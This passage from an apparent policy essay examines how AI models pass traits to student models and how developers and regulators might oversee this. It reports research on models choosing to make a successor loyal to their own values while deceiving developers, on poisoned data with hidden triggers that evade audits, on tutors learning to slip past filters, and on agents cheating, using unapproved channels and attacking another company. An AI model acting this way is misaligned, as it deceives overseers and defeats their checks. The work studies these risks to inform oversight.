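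Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models consistently answer "depends" or "equal preference" in concrete scenarios when researchers allow those answers. Of Hao and Ho's successor scenarios, only the one about the training batch has a neutral option, keeping the groups equal. The trained versions chose it in only 6% to 23% of answers, so their preference for their own group in this scenario is the most convincing of the successor results.

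In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ask models a sharper question about their successors. A passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development, inspired the question by describing an AI system that tries to align its successor to itself. In the question, the model is designing its successor's training. It can make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' official specification, even if the model's own preferences are lost, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values while appearing to evaluators to follow the specification. Unlike Hao and Ho's continuation option, the second choice explicitly involves deceiving the developers. Either way, the model would pass something on to its successor, so the criteria for teaching can't be used to distinguish the safe choice from the dangerous one.

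The main results pool this question with 4,173 others about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. On questions drawn from articles, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving systems raised it to 51%. The documents about good behaviour also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents.

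These results support the sceptical reading, because the models' answers depended on the stories about AI in their training data. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave.

They also demonstrate the transmission missing from Hao and Ho's experiments, in which models chose what a successor should learn but never had one to train. Language models wrote the added documents, including a synopsis of an imaginary film in which an AI called Lumen works to give its successors values that benefit people. Later models trained on the documents and changed as a result. But the researchers decided what the later models should learn, and the models that wrote the documents were carrying out the researchers' plan.

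## Which kinds of transmission call for oversight

Two facts matter when deciding whether to oversee a case in which one model learns from another: whether the sender is teaching, and whether what it passes on could do harm that neither the data nor the student's scores on its intended task would reveal. Often one is true without the other.

Sherpa's tutor has a strong claim to be teaching, but it poses little risk. People can read every message it sends, its student keeps nothing once the conversation is gone, and a bad lesson soon shows up as wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned to cheat at chess from lists of numbers. The teacher did nothing for the student's benefit, and a reader would have found no trace of chess in the data. Hatami and colleagues, who tested attributes including beards and headwear, found that preferences about faces can pass between models through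 a shape-counting task. A model that helps choose between people could have such a preference for a long time before anyone looked for it.

Teaching in the machine-teaching sense can also be dangerous, as when a person poisons training data. Some passive leakage poses no risk, such as a student model picking up its teacher's tendency to use bullet points.

### What the word "teaching" adds

If risk decides which cases need oversight, the word "teaching" might seem unnecessary, because an overseer could just ask how bad the outcome might be and how likely people are to miss it.

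But the overseer also has to decide where to intervene, and that depends on whether the sender is teaching. A sender that teaches produces its lessons because of their effect on the learner, so changing its incentives should change the lessons. Macina and colleagues' tutor, for example, gave away solutions far more often once its reward no longer discouraged this. Changing incentives in this way would not work for the model with the owl prompt, because nothing in its training depended on what a student would learn from its numbers. A developer who wants a different result has to change the data, the student or the way the student trains.

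Unlike passive leakage, a teacher in a training loop can also adapt to a filter. Training made the Sherpa tutor better at getting its messages past the gates. The developers wanted this, since the gates were there to let good help through. But if a loop rewarded a model for passing on something harmful, the same process would make it better at getting past filters meant to stop it.

The objection is still partly right. The useful evidence for oversight concerns the transmission's function and whether the sender responds to the learner. The cost criterion helps biologists recognise teaching but is of little use to an overseer. A regulation could also refer to rewards and training loops without using the word "teaching".

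### Records of which model wrote the data

Filters can't reliably remove a hidden trait, so a developer needs another way to find out which students may have one. If a company discovers that a model it has used for a year has an unwanted preference, a record of which model produced which data lets it list the students trained on that model's outputs and test those first, instead of having to suspect every student.

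The record should include the teacher's system prompt and any fine-tuning as well as the model's name, because an owl teacher and a neutral teacher can be the same model with different system prompts. It should also go back more than one generation, since the preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' experiment lasted ten. The base models of teacher and student are worth recording too, because traits pass through numbers most readily when the two match.

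No experiment has shown that records of the data's origin prevent harm, and a poisoner can supply false ones. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining these records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

### Tests of the student after training

Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models they had trained on poisoned data. In the simplest audit, one model asked the student questions such as what its favourite thing was, and another judged whether something seemed off. The judge flagged 100% of these evaluations for a poisoned model and 30% for a clean one. Petri, an automated system in which one model questions another over several turns, hardly distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one.

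With a false-alarm rate of 30%, a single flag is very weak evidence of poisoning. If a company asked 1,000 models one question each and 10 of them were poisoned, it would get 10 correct flags and about 297 false ones. Asking many questions would help, because only a poisoned model fails every time, but the company would need a clean model for comparison. Questioning also worked much worse on models that showed their preference only when a certain kind of phrase appeared. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase may never see the behaviour.

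An auditor looking for a hidden trait in a student should compare it with a student trained on neutral data. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that a student's preferences shift during fine-tuning even when its teacher has no special preference, so an auditor who compared the student with the untrained model could mistake ordinary drift for a hidden trait. The more probable an animal was at the start, the more its probability shifted (a correlation of 0.83 with mathematics data and 0.87 with numbers). Some preferences also rose sharply and then fell back during training, so a developer who releases a version saved partway through has to test that version.

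White-box audits examine a model's parameters or activations as well as its answers. Draganov and colleagues recommend them, for example to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, but didn't test them. The best evidence for these audits comes from a setting in which Vo and colleagues' last students no longer showed the owl preference in their answers but still showed it in their activations. However, Vo and colleagues already knew which shift to look for, and finding a trait that nobody has named is much harder.

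### Liminal training

Developers can also change how the student trains. Yanagisawa and colleagues' method, liminal training, discourages a student from moving away from its original predictions early on, then gradually relaxes. It minimises

ordinary training loss + λ · KL(original model ‖ student)

where the second term measures how far the student's probabilities for each next piece of text have moved from the original model's. In the main experiments, the student goes through the data three times. The weight λ is 1 during the first pass, then falls steadily to 0.5 by the end of the second and to zero by the end of the third.

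The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teachers with an animal prompt wrote either number sequences or step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong solutions and any mention of the animal. They then asked the student about its favourite animal and measured the probability that its answer would begin with the name of the animal in the teacher's prompt, averaged over training. The table gives changes from the untrained model in percentage points.

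| Average over five models | Neutral teacher, ordinary training | Animal teacher, ordinary training | Animal teacher, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's probability, after number data | +0.03 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Animal's probability, after mathematics data | −0.17 | +3.32 | +0.85 |
| Accuracy in mathematics | +25.2 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

The student kept almost all of its gain in mathematics and acquired much less of the preference. But one model, Gemma, accounts for most of the effect in the second row. Its figure fell from 13.32 to 4.14 points, while none of the other four exceeded 1.1 points even with ordinary training. Llama gained 7.3 points less in mathematics with liminal training, which the average doesn't show. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the student's layers were less reliable, and stopping training early didn't prevent the transfer.

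In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano wrote its solutions in French. A small Qwen model trained on them in the ordinary way answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training, compared with 5.5% beforehand. With liminal training the figure stayed at 5.5%, but the student's gain in mathematics was about a quarter smaller (accuracy rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, instead of 59.1%). Applying the penalty only during the last pass gave worse results on both measures, with 39.1% of answers in French and 42.0% accuracy. The French was visible in the data, so this experiment concerns separating a skill from a style of writing, not hidden traits.

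These results can be true alongside those of Feng and colleagues, despite seeming to conflict with them. Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to a student's *parameters* can strengthen hidden transfer, whereas liminal training penalises changes to the student's *predictions*. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that every method of keeping a student close to its starting point will protect it. Feng and colleagues also showed that the learning rate makes a large difference, but Yanagisawa and colleagues used only one.

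Liminal training needs an extra calculation with the original model at every step. More importantly, Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably pass on misaligned behaviour, so they have no evidence that their method would stop it. They also didn't check for side effects on safety or on how well the student follows instructions. For now, liminal training is a promising method for suppressing preferences and habits of style.

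### Rewards, shared messages and successors

If a tutor or problem-setter learns from a reward, its overseer should first read the reward formula. A reader of R-Zero's formula, for example, could have seen in advance that a trick question can score as high as a useful one. Someone should also read the highest-scoring lessons, because the formula doesn't show which shortcuts training will find. Training a copy of the tutor or problem-setter with a student that can't learn would then show how much of its behaviour depends on the student's learning.

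The overseer can limit what agents read from one another. Some agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even after seeing a cheat rejected, so it would be safer to keep submissions out of the shared record until someone has checked them against tests the agents can't see. Cutting off all messages would be a mistake, because a teammate's warning greatly reduced cheating. These limits also work only on channels the developer knows about, and OpenAI's agents had found one that the company hadn't approved.

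Human approval makes most sense where a model shapes its successor, since a mistake there can carry over into every later model. The case for approval is precautionary, not experimental, because Hao and Ho's models never trained the successors they configured. Hidden traits pass most easily when a successor has the same base model as the model that wrote its training data. They are hardest to see in the data itself, so approval based on skimming the data would achieve little. The approver needs the records and audits, and ideally a second successor trained on a neutral mixture for comparison.

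### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. If a company trained its model directly on another model's outputs, whether through distillation or AI feedback in reinforcement learning, the summary has to name the other model if that model is on the market and describe it otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, which supervises these rules, has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

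This is close to the record that hidden traits call for, but less detailed. The template doesn't require the teacher's prompt, so a company could fill it in correctly without revealing that its teacher had been prompted to love owls. It also doesn't require the amount of data from each source. It exempts the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as by writing text descriptions of images. A company might argue that this exemption covers paraphrasing, although Gisler and colleagues passed on preferences through paraphrases. A company that buys an existing private dataset of another model's answers can describe it in general terms. A model that only selects training examples, as in one of Hao and Ho's scenarios, hasn't generated any data to report.

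The summary leaves out text that a model reads while in use, unless the model "actively learns" from it. It therefore excludes messages between agents. It would also exclude Sherpa's tutoring conversations, because the student never trains on them.

A voluntary code of practice adds to these duties. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code, asks which models and methods generated the synthetic data and what the training process is designed to optimise. This is the closest the European rules come to an inspection of rewards. But the form covers the model on the market, so it might omit the reward used to train a problem-setting model that was never released. Authorities see the answers only on request, and the public doesn't see them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the documentation commitment also exempts free,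 open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to covering successors, but it applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Companies that sign must tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six months. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and a tendency to collude with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

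Each company also has to write its own safety framework, with measurable levels of risk and the safeguards needed at each. Under the chapter, the company decides whether AI-run research gets its own level and whether a person must approve a model's choices about its successor. The chapter lists reviewing training data for signs of poisoning and giving agents identities and special communication protocols only as examples. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could catch a hidden trait. However, outside evaluators may get their access through an ordinary programming interface, which wouldn't be enough for a white-box audit.

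### American measures against copying

US measures concern the narrower problem of foreign companies copying American models. In April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about copying through proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that the government promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways of holding the copiers accountable.

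The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would go further. The bill targets foreign adversaries that extract key features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee vote was 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put Chinese developers of downloadable models on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

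These measures rightly put pressure on the copier. The copying companies chose the questions and the data, and Claude wasn't teaching anyone's student model. But the bill would not affect a company that distils its own model, a downloadable model or an American competitor's.

The safety argument for the measures also differs from the one about hidden traits. The memorandum, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, warns that copiers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The danger here is that a student acquires its teacher's abilities without a trait that people want it to have, the readiness to refuse dangerous requests. This would show up in tests of the student's refusals but not in records of where the data came from.

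The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) shares the concern about lost safeguards and supports a law, but argues that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. This is a serious flaw, because a company writes its own terms and could make harmless research count as extraction by forbidding it.

Another US rule took effect on November 19. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may make it harder to train a student, but it does not limit what the student learns from.

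| Case | EU training-data summary | EU code of practice | US measures on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company distils its own model | Describes or names the model | Asks for methods as well | Not covered |
| A foreign company copies an American model | Should name the model, if the copier sells in the EU | Asks for methods, if the copier signs | Main target |
| Hidden traits | Gives the source but not its prompt | Testing might find them in the most advanced models | Not covered |
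| A tutor talks to a student that doesn't train | Not covered | Only as part of how a model is used | Not covered |
| A model writes practice problems | Describes or names the model | May not reveal its reward | Not covered |
| Agents read one another's work | Not covered | Suggests identities and protocols | Not covered |
| A model shapes its successor | Only if it generates data | Asks about its role in development | Not covered |

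### The case against new duties

More detailed records would add paperwork and put companies' trade secrets at risk. The European Commission decided against requiring companies to disclose the exact mixture of their training data for the sake of trade secrets, and the prompts and rewards that a company uses to generate data are at least as revealing. The burden also falls hardest on small companies, for which the code allows simpler reporting. A fair compromise would be for companies to keep detailed records internally and show them to a regulator only when there is a reason to look.

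Synthetic data is also so common that a duty triggered by any use of it would apply to almost every developer. Distillation is an ordinary way to build a smaller model, and text collected from the internet includes an unknown amount of AI writing whose source nobody can trace. The Commission's template partly avoids this problem by focusing on companies that deliberately train on a model's outputs. Audits could be more selective still, giving priority to students that share a base model with their teacher or will have a lot of freedom to act.

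The strongest objection to a duty to look for hidden traits is that there is no known case of one doing harm outside experiments. Most of the experiments are about favourite animals, and Yanagisawa and colleagues were unable to pass on misalignment, which suggests that worse traits don't transfer easily in every setting. Dubiński and colleagues' chess cheat shows that such traits can sometimes transfer. Developers who never test for a hidden trait won't find one, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. But that reasoning would support a duty to look for almost anything, so it can't justify an expensive one by itself.

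Keeping records is justified, because prompts take little space to store and nobody can reconstruct them years later. A legal requirement to use liminal training would be premature. There is stronger evidence of real harm from agents that share messages. OpenAI's agents attacked another company after coordinating on their message board, though METR couldn't establish how much the board itself changed their behaviour. Yet the EU's data summary doesn't cover such messages, and the EU's code only suggests safeguards for them.
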